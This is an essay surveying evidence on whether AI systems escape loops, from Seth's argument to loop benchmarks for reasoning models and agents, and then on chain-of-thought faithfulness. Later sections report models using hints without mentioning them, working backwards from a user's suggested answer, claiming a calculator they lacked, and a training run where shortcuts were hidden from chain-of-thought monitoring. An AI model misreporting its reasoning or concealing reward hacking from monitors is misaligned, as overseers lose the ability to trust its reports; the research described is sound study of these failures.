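AI systems provide evidence against one of Lucas's supporting premises. He held that an inconsistent machine would "say absolutely anything", and he inferred from people's selectiveness that they are not inconsistent machines. A language model may give two different dates for the same battle in one conversation, but it doesn't go on to assert that 0 = 1, because it doesn't draw every consequence of what it has written. It will often withdraw one of the dates when a user points out the conflict. So a machine can be inconsistent and still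 be selective. A language model can also argue for the Gödel sentence of a proof checker's logic as a mathematician would, by writing that the sentence is true if the logic is consistent and giving the usual reasons for thinking that the logic is consistent.

Lucas allowed that a machine might be complex enough to answer Gödel's question correctly, but he said it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. He defined a machine as something whose parts each either do what their construction and initial state determine or choose at random among a fixed number of operations. A language model fits this definition, since it consists of fixed arithmetic and a random draw from a finite list of tokens. A defender of Penrose can still deny that such a model understands what it proves, but would need a reason other than its failure to prove certain theorems.

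## Whether living bodies escape loops that AI systems cannot

Lucas and Penrose argued from theorems about ideal machines. The neuroscientist Anil Seth starts from a real machine at Madrid airport. In Freethink's *Why AI gets stuck in infinite loops*, a reprint of his essay for Big Think, he describes an automatic jet bridge that approached his plane, faltered, withdrew and tried again, over and over, until a worker saw the problem and solved it. Seth suspects that AI systems will always be liable to get stuck like this, and that people almost never do because they are alive. His argument runs roughly as follows:

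1. A system that monitors itself can leave many loops, but its monitor may fail, and so may a monitor of that monitor. Only an endless stack of monitors would be safe.
2. An algorithm is only a sequence of states. It is the same algorithm whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps.
3. A living body exists in physical time and will decay unless it keeps itself going.
4. This constant pressure tells an animal what matters, so the animal almost always finds a way out of a loop.
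5. AI systems that rely on Turing's kind of computation lack this pressure, so they will always lack some of the intelligence of living things.

Seth offers this as a hypothesis. He adds that consciousness may be what brings together all the information relevant to survival. If so, escaping loops in an open-ended world may require consciousness too.

The first step is true only if every monitor has to be right. A watchdog timer can be wrong about whether a task is endless, but it doesn't get stuck working on the question. The jet bridge needed only a counter that called a worker after the third failed approach. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) makes a similar point against Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that general AI would need a perfect model of the human brain. Rapaport replies that people are not perfect drivers, so a self-driving car only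 needs to have fewer serious accidents than they do.

Seth says that most people can manage only about three levels of self-monitoring, such as knowing that they know that they know. He infers that people must escape loops in some other way, which he looks for in the body. But a system with a few fallible monitors, a time limit and someone to ask for help might escape loops nearly as often as people do, without a body or an endless stack of monitors.

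### The problem of what is relevant

Seth connects loops with the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. It began as a problem about writing down knowledge in logic. A robot's knowledge base has to include the fact that moving a box leaves its colour, the position of the door and nearly everything else unchanged. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, it might need almost 100,000 statements that a particular action does not change a particular fact. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that facts persist unless something changes them.

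A broader problem is how a thinker picks out what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot works through the consequences of pulling out the wagon that holds the battery, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that doing so won't change the colour of the walls. Its designers build another robot that ignores irrelevant consequences, but that one is still identifying consequences to ignore when its bomb explodes. Neither robot repeats a thought, so a loop detector would find nothing wrong, but to an onlooker they seem as stuck as the jet bridge.

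In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) use this problem to argue that living things are not computers. They say that an algorithm operates in a "small world", where somebody has defined every problem beforehand, while organisms live in a "large world", where clues are scarce and ambiguous and nobody can list everything that might matter. Suppose the jet bridge kept withdrawing because a gull had settled on its sensor. Its engineers had not listed gulls, and they could not have listed everything that might cover a sensor.

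A program can use rules of thumb to shorten a search. But to choose a suitable rule, it must already have picked out the relevant features of its situation. If picking them out is another search, that search needs limits too, and setting those limits is a further problem, and so on without end. Organisms do pick out what is relevant, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can fully capture how they do it. They trace the ability to the way a living cell keeps making and repairing its own parts. Some things help the cell continue and others threaten it, so it has goals of its own, and what is relevant to it depends on those goals.

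This regress, like Lewis Carroll's, starts only if a thinker has to justify each step before taking it. A bacterium swims towards sugar because natural selection gave it receptors for sugar, not because it worked out that sugar is relevant. Training can similarly make a language model respond to some features of a situation more than others. If someone describes the jet bridge to a current model and mentions the gull among twenty other details, the model will probably suggest the gull as the cause, even though nobody gave it a list of things that can cover sensors.

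Jaeger and colleagues would say that people supplied this frame, since they hold that a programmer can supply one indirectly, through training. An organism, in their view, sets its own goals. That difference may be important, but it concerns where a goal came from, and the gull is equally relevant to the bridge's task whoever set it. They also accept that algorithms can mimic parts of the process and deny only that an algorithm could capture all of it, but mimicking part of it would have been enough to free the jet bridge.

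Some writers who share much of Jaeger and colleagues' outlook disagree with them about computation. *Closing the Loop* (2024) accepts that no algorithm fully captures how organisms find what is relevant, but objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only Turing machines and conventional computers, not unconventional kinds of computing. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) goes further and offers a formal model of the process that Jaeger and colleagues say cannot be formalised. If that model is adequate, their main conclusion is false.

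Seth also mentions a proposal by the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan that consciousness helps to solve, or at least sidestep, the frame problem. Shanahan based this on global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes compete to broadcast information to all the others. An engineer could try to build this in software, so the proposal gives little support to the view that a living body is necessary.

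### Clocks, batteries and hunger

The second step of Seth's argument is true of algorithms on paper, since a table of rules specifies no speed. But a running computer is what gets stuck, and it has a clock, uses energy and receives signals from outside. A program that reads the clock and stops searching at noon will get less far on a slow computer than on a fast one, so the time between steps affects the result. A low battery makes a robot vacuum cleaner leave the corner it is cleaning and drive to its charger.

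Seth could reply that a clock reading is just another symbol to a program, whereas time is part of everything that happens in a body, from the chemistry of its cells to how long an afternoon feels. He may be right that this difference matters for conscious experience, but a program needs only the symbol to leave a loop.

Seth writes that people "can never be caught in infinite loops" because they never exist outside time. In that sense the jet bridge can't be caught in one either, because its motor will eventually wear out. It would be useful to compare how long people and machines stay stuck, and whether they get out before the loop does any harm.

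Hunger works much like the battery signal. It will interrupt a person going round START, GOTO START, but it will also interrupt her halfway through counting ballot papers. So the need to stay alive explains why nobody repeats a task forever, but not how people distinguish pointless repetition from useful repetition. Seth thinks this need also makes some things stand out as relevant. That is plausible for a thirsty animal looking for water, but less so for someone who realises that Hofstadter's rules can never produce MU, since her survival doesn't depend on the number of I's in a string.

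### Loops in people and other animals

A person with transient global amnesia suddenly stops forming lasting memories. According to the *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*, an attack lasts six to eight hours on average and at most a day, and patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. They are awake, know who they are and can still cook or drive, but they are troubled and repeatedly ask what time it is and what is going on. *Transient Global Amnesia Associated with an Acute Infarction at the Cingulate Gyrus* describes a 62-year-old man who asked his wife every ten minutes for two hours what time it was and what they had been doing that day. He had another attack the next day.

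The condition is rare. Gindes, Kimiagar and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical features and prognosis of transient global amnesia in Israel*, reviewed 104 patients at one hospital and estimated about 2.5 cases a year per 100,000 people. They describe other cognitive functions as normal during an attack. Patients are alive and conscious, and have good reason to want to know what is happening to them, but they stay in the loop until their memory recovers. Asking the time is sensible for a confused person, and patients repeat the question because they don't remember asking it.

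Damage to the frontal lobes can cause perseveration, in which people keep repeating something despite evidence that it no longer works. The psychologist Brenda Milner tested this in 1963 by asking patients to sort cards by colour, shape or number. She told them only whether each choice was right or wrong, and after ten correct choices in a row she changed the rule without warning. Patients with damage to a certain part of the frontal lobes often kept using the old rule even though she repeatedly told them they were wrong.

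Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may check the stove again and again, although she usually recognises that the checking is excessive. A person can therefore recognise a loop without being able to leave it. The loop argument assumes that these two abilities go together, since its defenders take a person's stopping as evidence that she has understood.

Seth himself lists perseveration and compulsions, along with some behaviour in severe autism, Tourette's syndrome and addiction. He writes "almost always" because of these cases, but he thinks that in a sense they support his view, because they reflect disturbances of normal function. An engineer could defend the jet bridge in the same way, since a working bridge docks with the plane. If human failures are excused as malfunctions, a machine's malfunctions should be excused too.

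The best-known animal example of a loop is the digger wasp *Sphex*. She drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had done this to one wasp forty times in a row, and she never changed her routine. Hofstadter and Dennett made the story famous as an example of mindless behaviour.

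In *The Sphex Story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the experiments behind the anecdote and found that their results had always been mixed. Fabre had met other wasps that pulled the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. These wasps don't usually repeat the routine endlessly, but writers on the mind kept retelling the story without the contrary evidence. The story therefore doesn't establish that insects are rigid automata.

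Army ants are a better example of living things in a fatal loop. Each ant follows the scent of those ahead, so if the head of a column meets its own tail, the ants may walk in a circle until they die. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described such a circle, about 370 metres round, which took each ant two and a half hours to complete. The ants had bodies that needed food and rest, and they had plenty of physical time, but neither helped them notice the way out.

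### How often reasoning models repeat themselves

Language models already repeated themselves before they began writing out chains of thought. Pipis and colleagues recount that work published in 2020 drew wide attention to the dull, repetitive text that models such as GPT-2 produced at low temperatures. The problem became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, whose training examples contain a lot of backtracking and restating.

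Larger models looped less often on the contest problems that Pipis and colleagues used. At a temperature of zero, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion in 37%. Harder problems produced more loops. The small OpenThinker model looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest.

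For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test, LoopBench, from the kinds of task that seemed most likely to cause loops. Its 700 problems include long division, square roots to many digits, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. They counted both repeated digits and repeated statements. The table shows what share of answers looped for some of the models, on LoopBench and on a 2025 school mathematics contest.

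| Model | LoopBench | 2025 contest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 56.3% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning mode | 5.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning mode | 4.7% | 0% |

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between size and looping, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan's figures, looping falls steadily with size among the DeepSeek models and hardly changes among the Qwen3 models. Size may help in some families and on some tasks, but training makes a larger difference. Qwen3-8B looped less than half as often as the DeepSeek model of nearly the same size. The best closed models of 2025 looped in about one in twenty answers to problems the researchers had selected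 to cause loops.

Training to reason seems to encourage loops of repeated statements in particular. Open reasoning models repeated statements in 4% to 45% of their LoopBench answers, compared with less than 3% for models without that training. Both groups often repeated digits. Raising the temperature reduced repetition, but some models still repeated digits at a temperature of 1.

In the cases that Duan and colleagues examined, a statement loop usually began when the model reached an impasse. It wrote more and more sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait", each time proposing to try again. These sentences came to mean the same thing before their wording became identical. Once the wording repeated too, the model's predictions relied mostly on the very beginning of the text and on the latest part, which now consisted of repetition. Pipis and colleagues found that models grew more confident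 in continuing a repetition the longer it went on.

A model can also keep making the same mistake. OpenThinker had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made an error that led to a contradiction, then started again several times, making the same error and reaching the same contradiction each time.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small model that they trained to navigate a maze. Five paths led from a central point, and only one reached the goal. After a wrong path, the model went back and chose again. In the training examples, each choice among the five was random. The model learned almost equal probabilities, but its slight preference for some paths persisted from one visit to the next. At a temperature of zero, it therefore kept entering the same dead ends and reached the goal in only 44% of trials. The researchers then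 changed the training examples to slightly favour untried paths. A model trained on these never repeated a path and always reached the goal.

At least in this maze, the model had lacked a tendency to try something new after a failure, and different examples gave it that tendency. The model needed neither a body nor a random choice at the time of use. Duan and colleagues propose a different remedy for full-sized models, a monitor that tracks a model's internal states and warns of a statement loop before the wording repeats.

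### Agents that repeat failed actions

Like the jet bridge, AI agents act on the world, using tools and responding to the results, so they are a closer comparison than systems that only write text. An agent that returns to an earlier situation is not necessarily stuck, because it may take a different route the next time. *TIDE* (2026) therefore counts a loop only when an agent repeats a cycle immediately after completing it. Other studies use looser definitions, so loop rates are not directly comparable across studies.

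Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, counted any tool call that repeated an earlier call and got the same result. In one task, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched three times for an unvisited server and found the same one each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. On 300 tasks of this general type, the small model Qwen3-8B repeated itself at least once in 29.0% of runs, and Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 21.3%. One repeated call was enough for a run to be counted, so these figures overstate how often the agents got stuck.

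Agents often replace the older part of their history with a summary to save space. With summaries, the rate rose to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B and 34.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs and had it choose its next action eight times from each, with and without the record of its latest call. It repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. The patient who keeps asking his wife the time is in a similar position, because his question is reasonable but he has no usable record of having asked it.

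Missing records don't explain every repetition, because Qwen3-8B also repeated calls that were still in its context word for word. Like Milner's patients, it had the information it needed but did not act on it. When Chen and colleagues added a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning, the agent still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before, and its success rate barely changed.

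Training worked better than blocking. The researchers trained the agent to prefer, at each point where it had repeated itself, the first new action it took later in the same run. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a repeated call fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Where it had previously looped, it now often just gave a final answer. The same training raised the larger Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

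The study also included a version of the night nurse's problem, in which some repetitions are useful. At 80 points, an earlier call had returned different results at different times, so it made sense to try it again. Even before the special training, Qwen3-8B repeated the call 51.7% of the time at these points, but only 16.5% of the time at points where repeating it was useless. After training, the figures were 36.1% and 8.3%, so the model repeated calls less often in both cases but still did so more often when repetition was useful.

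In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), agents had to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those cases. On medium tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of those cases and Llama in 17%. On the hardest tasks, some weaker models returned to the same page six or seven times on average. An agent in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) made the same call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of samples, and in one run it repeatedly announced that it was giving up.

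Many AI systems stop loops by setting a limit. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), about a fifth of the agents' actions were repeats, and an agent had to stop if it took the same action more than three times on an unchanged page. New input may also help. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that an agent with moderately noisy perception had fewer loops and more successes than one with accurate perception, though this is only a correlation.

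*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) is the most direct test of Seth's claim about monitors. It used a fast model called Jev, which picks an action from a list without writing out any reasoning. In one household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in uncooled, then opened, closed and examined the microwave until it reached the limit of 100 actions. The researchers added a simple monitor. When Jev proposed an action it had already taken twice in the same situation, a language model took over for two actions. The language model took the tomato out, and Jev completed the task seven steps after the monitor intervened.

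The table gives the share of tasks completed. In the middle column, the monitor made Jev take its next-best action instead of calling for help. The last column is an average over seven language models.

| Test | Jev alone | Next-best action | Brief help from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| Finding and fetching objects | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% |
| Cooking | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% |

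The monitor compares only selected features of a situation, and it cannot detect an agent that wanders without repeating itself. It also intervenes too late if Jev has already done something irreversible, which is a particular risk in cooking. But these results did not require a second monitor to watch the first. Forcing Jev to do something different helped, and letting a language model choose what to do helped much more.

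One of the seven language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also attempted all 334 tasks without Jev and completed every one within 100 actions. Agents can now work much longer than that. The team of agents that wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 11 days, although a researcher directed it and one agent could get stuck without holding up the rest.

### A difference of kind or of degree

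The evidence so far suggests that people and AI agents differ only in degree in their ability to escape loops. Both repeat themselves when they lose the record of what they have done, and both sometimes fail to use evidence in front of them. A time limit or outside help can get either out of a loop. The rate of looping varies more than tenfold between models on the same problems, and training cut it by 90% in one model. If computation itself were the obstacle, we would expect no change in training to reduce the rate.

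Seth can fairly reply that these tests are too easy. They are short and use artificial settings with a limited choice of actions. His claim is about an open-ended world, so an agent that completes 334 such tasks might still get stuck in a place like an airport.

A fairer test would give people and AI agents the same long job in surroundings not prepared for them, with equal access to clocks, notes and outside help. The results would support Seth if the agents kept getting stuck in loops at a rate that better training and more memory did not reduce, while healthy people nearly always escaped them.

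Even that result would not show that life made the difference, because people might be better at the job for other reasons. Researchers could test this by comparing two machines of equal skill. One would run ordinary software that has to keep its battery charged. The other would use what Seth calls mortal computation, in which a program depends on its particular hardware and ends when that hardware fails. If only the second machine escaped its loops, physical upkeep would matter, as Seth thinks. If the first did just as well, having something to maintain would be enough, and ordinary software can have that. Seth doubts that even mortal computation would escape loops completely, so he might not accept the second machine's failure as evidence against him.

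## Testing whether a conclusion was reached for its stated reasons

An AI agent that gets out of a loop may have recognised that it was making no progress, or it may just have been lucky. A correct answer may also have been luck. A computer-checked proof supports its theorem no matter how an AI system found it, but most conclusions come without such a proof, so people want to know what the system based them on.

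An inferred conclusion is one that a thinker believes because of her premises, and Woodward's test of causation turns this "because" into predictions. If a thinker reached a conclusion because of certain premises, then:

1. Different premises should lead the thinker to whatever conclusion they support.
2. Changes that don't affect this support, such as new wording, should leave the conclusion alone.
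3. Replacing the inner state that represents a premise should have the same effect as replacing the premise.

Nobody can check the last prediction very precisely in a person, but in a language model, researchers can read and overwrite any number the model calculates to produce a word.

An experimenter who changes a premise should work out beforehand which new conclusion it supports, then check that the thinker reaches that one. A change of conclusion isn't enough by itself, because a blow to the head can also change what a person believes, as it did with Ben.

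A conclusion that stays the same when a premise is changed is also hard to interpret, because the premise may still have been one of the reasons for it. Anna saw that the roofs, the street and the garden were all wet, and concluded that it had rained. The wet garden was one of her reasons, but she would have reached the same conclusion if a tree had kept the garden dry. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an assertion in an argument is irrelevant if one can replace it with its negation and still get the same answer. That test would wrongly count the wet garden as irrelevant. To discover that it was one of her reasons, an experimenter would have to change several of her premises at once.

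### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model added "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

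The individual units of a language model, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. They then traced which features had strengthened which others on the way to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

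This diagram described the imitation, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave a word that wasn't a capital. They then used a prompt about Oakland to find the California features, and activated these in place of the Texas features. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

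The last result is the most informative because the model gave the wrong word that follows from the replaced step, while damage alone might have produced any wrong word. The string machine passed the same kind of test when it wrote "S" instead of "Q" after someone changed one of its lines.

The researchers also found direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features that bypassed Texas. So the answer had two causes, a two-step inference and a simple association. People's answers can have both too, since an American may know that Austin is the capital of Texas and also have often heard "Dallas" and "Austin" together. The swap shows that the route through Texas could decide the answer, but not how much each route contributed to the original answer. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and they had to activate them more strongly for some places that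 are not US states.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the same study, the researchers compared two calculations whose written steps look equally sound. To find the square root of 0.64, the model actually computed the square root of 64. In the other problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot compute such a cosine directly. A user told it that he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5, and got 4.

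Features inside the model for the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 had produced the 0.8. The model had divided the user's answer by 5 and presented the result as a cosine. If the angle is in radians, the correct cosine is about 0.755, and the product is about 3.8.

When the researchers varied the answer the user suggested, the model's written working on the cosine problem always ended at the suggested number. On the square-root problem, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always reached the right answer, so its answer there depended on the number in the question and not on the suggestion.

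When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of any calculation and think the model guessed, although their method might have missed one.

The model's use of the hint was somewhat reasonable, because someone who says he has worked out an answer gives others some reason to believe it, and 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. But the model did not write "You say the answer is 4, so the cosine must be 0.8", and the reasons it gave instead were not the ones that had produced its answer.

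### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Researchers can check for such mismatches without looking inside a model. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. They then read the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer, to see whether it mentioned using the hint.

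The experiment used six kinds of hint. In one, the user says that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. In another, the answer appears in the question's hidden data, and in a third, a message says that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. On average, the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

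The researchers also trained a model in settings where a shortcut earned full marks. It learned to take the shortcut almost every time, but in most of the settings it mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The share of influential hints that a model mentioned ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. Models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency, which they mentioned 35.5% of the time.

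So leaving out hints is not a fixed property of language models. The percentages are also less exact than they look, because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A model that uses a hint without mentioning it has misreported its reasoning, but it may still have reasoned. Suppose Anna is unsure of a biology question, hears a professor's opinion and changes her answer. If she then explains her answer with a paragraph about enzymes and leaves out the professor, she has misreported her reasons, even though it was sensible to rely on an expert's opinion. The hint test shows that a chain of thought can omit a cause of the model's answer. To judge whether the answer was reasonable, we also have to ask whether that cause was a reason to accept it.

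The mismatch can appear without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter. At least one argument must be wrong, and the "yes" seems to have come before either of them. Models that write out long chains of thought did better but still sometimes failed.

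### Training that hides the shortcut

Training can make a model's reports less accurate while making them look better. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which this happened. The run was not part of any model Google released. The model could score well by taking shortcuts instead of doing its tasks properly, and its score also depended on what it wrote in its chain of thought.

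During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% rarer in the chains of thought, so someone who read only those would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the marks did not depend on the chain of thought, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

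The comparison run makes this persuasive because it indicates that pressure on the written reasoning caused the omission. The result also means that a high score on a test like Young's could mislead. If a developer trained a model to mention every hint, it might mention even those that had made no difference to its answer.

### Whether the written steps do any work

A chain of thought might leave out one cause of an answer and still contain others. Researchers have to change the written steps to find out whether those steps contribute to the answer.

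Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with puzzles about invented names, so that the models couldn't rely on memorised facts. Suppose a prompt states that Pliv's teacher is Dorn, that Dorn's neighbour is Hask, and that Zeb's neighbour is Mirt. Asked for the neighbour of Pliv's teacher, the model writes "Dorn" as its first step and then answers "Hask". The researchers also run a version in which Pliv's teacher is Zeb, and record the model's internal activity where it writes "Zeb". They then replace the activity at "Dorn" in the original run with this recorded activity. The text still contains the word "Dorn", but if the model relies on what it represents at that point, its answer should change to "Mirt".

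The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, on puzzles of two to six steps.

| What the researchers replaced | How often the answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Internal activity at the written step | 76.9% |
| Internal activity at a random other place | 11.3% |
| Internal activity at the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| The written word itself | 88.2% |
| Internal activity after the model had answered | 0% |

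The content of about three quarters of the written steps therefore affected the answer. This is close to the 83% the researchers found when they replaced the fact a step depended on. The rate for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was lower, at 54.8%, and fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones. Its longer chains still looked like reasoning, but the content of most of their steps did not affect the answer.

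Changing the written word produced a higher figure than changing the activity behind it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing only the text overstates how much the original step mattered, since a model may respond to the altered text when it rereads it. But their puzzles are simpler than most reasoning, and they tested only two small models from one family.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used more ordinary problems. They took correct answers by Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, put an error into one of the written steps, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on questions about academic subjects and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. In the school problems it usually carried on as if the error weren't there. The kind of error mattered much less than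 the difficulty of the task. Wrong numbers rarely led to a wrong answer on school problems, but did so 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic.

Jia and Mu call the written steps "decorative" on easy tasks, because the answer doesn't depend on them. The answer may still have good grounds. If Anna finds "7 + 5 = 13" in her own notes, she should ignore it and add the numbers again. Her answer then depends on the numbers in the question, as it should. If a model follows a false step, its written reasoning does affect its answer, but the answer is wrong. Ideally, a model would follow its steps when they are right and correct them when they are wrong, and detecting this requires testing it with both kinds of steps.

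### People who give the wrong reasons

People also misreport why they think what they do, so it would be unfair to hold these failures against machines alone. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Position made a large difference. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. When asked why, people talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone, when asked, denied that it could have affected their choice.

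Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often match what outsiders guess after hearing a description of the situation. They concluded that people often infer a plausible cause for their judgements rather than observing the actual cause. Such an explanation is right when the plausible cause is the actual one.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out that the last digit was 5. When asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's accounts of addition, but learned to add in some other way.

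Perhaps the stockings on the right felt softer because people handled them last, and people chose them because they felt softer. If so, people gave a real cause of their choice and were wrong only about why the stockings felt softer.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues removed this doubt in 2005 with a card trick. They showed people photographs of two faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph so they could explain their choice. On some trials they secretly handed over the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they usually explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Some mentioned a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have, so that feature can't have caused the choice. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

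In 2012 Hall, Johansson and a colleague used a similar trick with moral opinions, where one would expect people to know their own reasons better. After people filled in a questionnaire, a hidden strip of paper reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. When they discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer.

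These experiments don't show that people never reason. Anna's belief that it had rained could depend on the wet roofs in the right way even if she later gave a muddled account of it. Likewise, a language model's false explanation doesn't show that it failed to reason. The tasks are too different for the percentages to show whether people or models report their reasons better. For example, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings had no good reason for their choice to report.

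Models have one advantage over the people in these experiments, who explained their choices afterwards, when the explanation could no longer affect the choice. A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and uses it to calculate the answer, so the written reasons can be among the causes. In most of the puzzles that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane gave Qwen3-4B, the written reasons did help cause the answer.

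### How far the methods reach

Experiments inside models still cover only selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they reported cases where the diagrams had worked. Even in those cases, the diagrams captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers could show that the model worked backwards from the user's answer to the cosine problem, but not why it attended to that answer.

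Researchers can also find a mechanism where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard methods of the time found "activity" that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that methods for explaining AI systems, including some that test causes, can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose settings are random. The random replacements in the table are a check against this error. If they had changed the answer as often as the targeted ones, the experiment would have shown nothing about the written steps.

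For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some researchers still pursue the older aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons and can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

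Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Experiments on the text alone will miss more of what such models do. Newer tools are meant to read the unwritten steps directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessor, though they present this result as preliminary.

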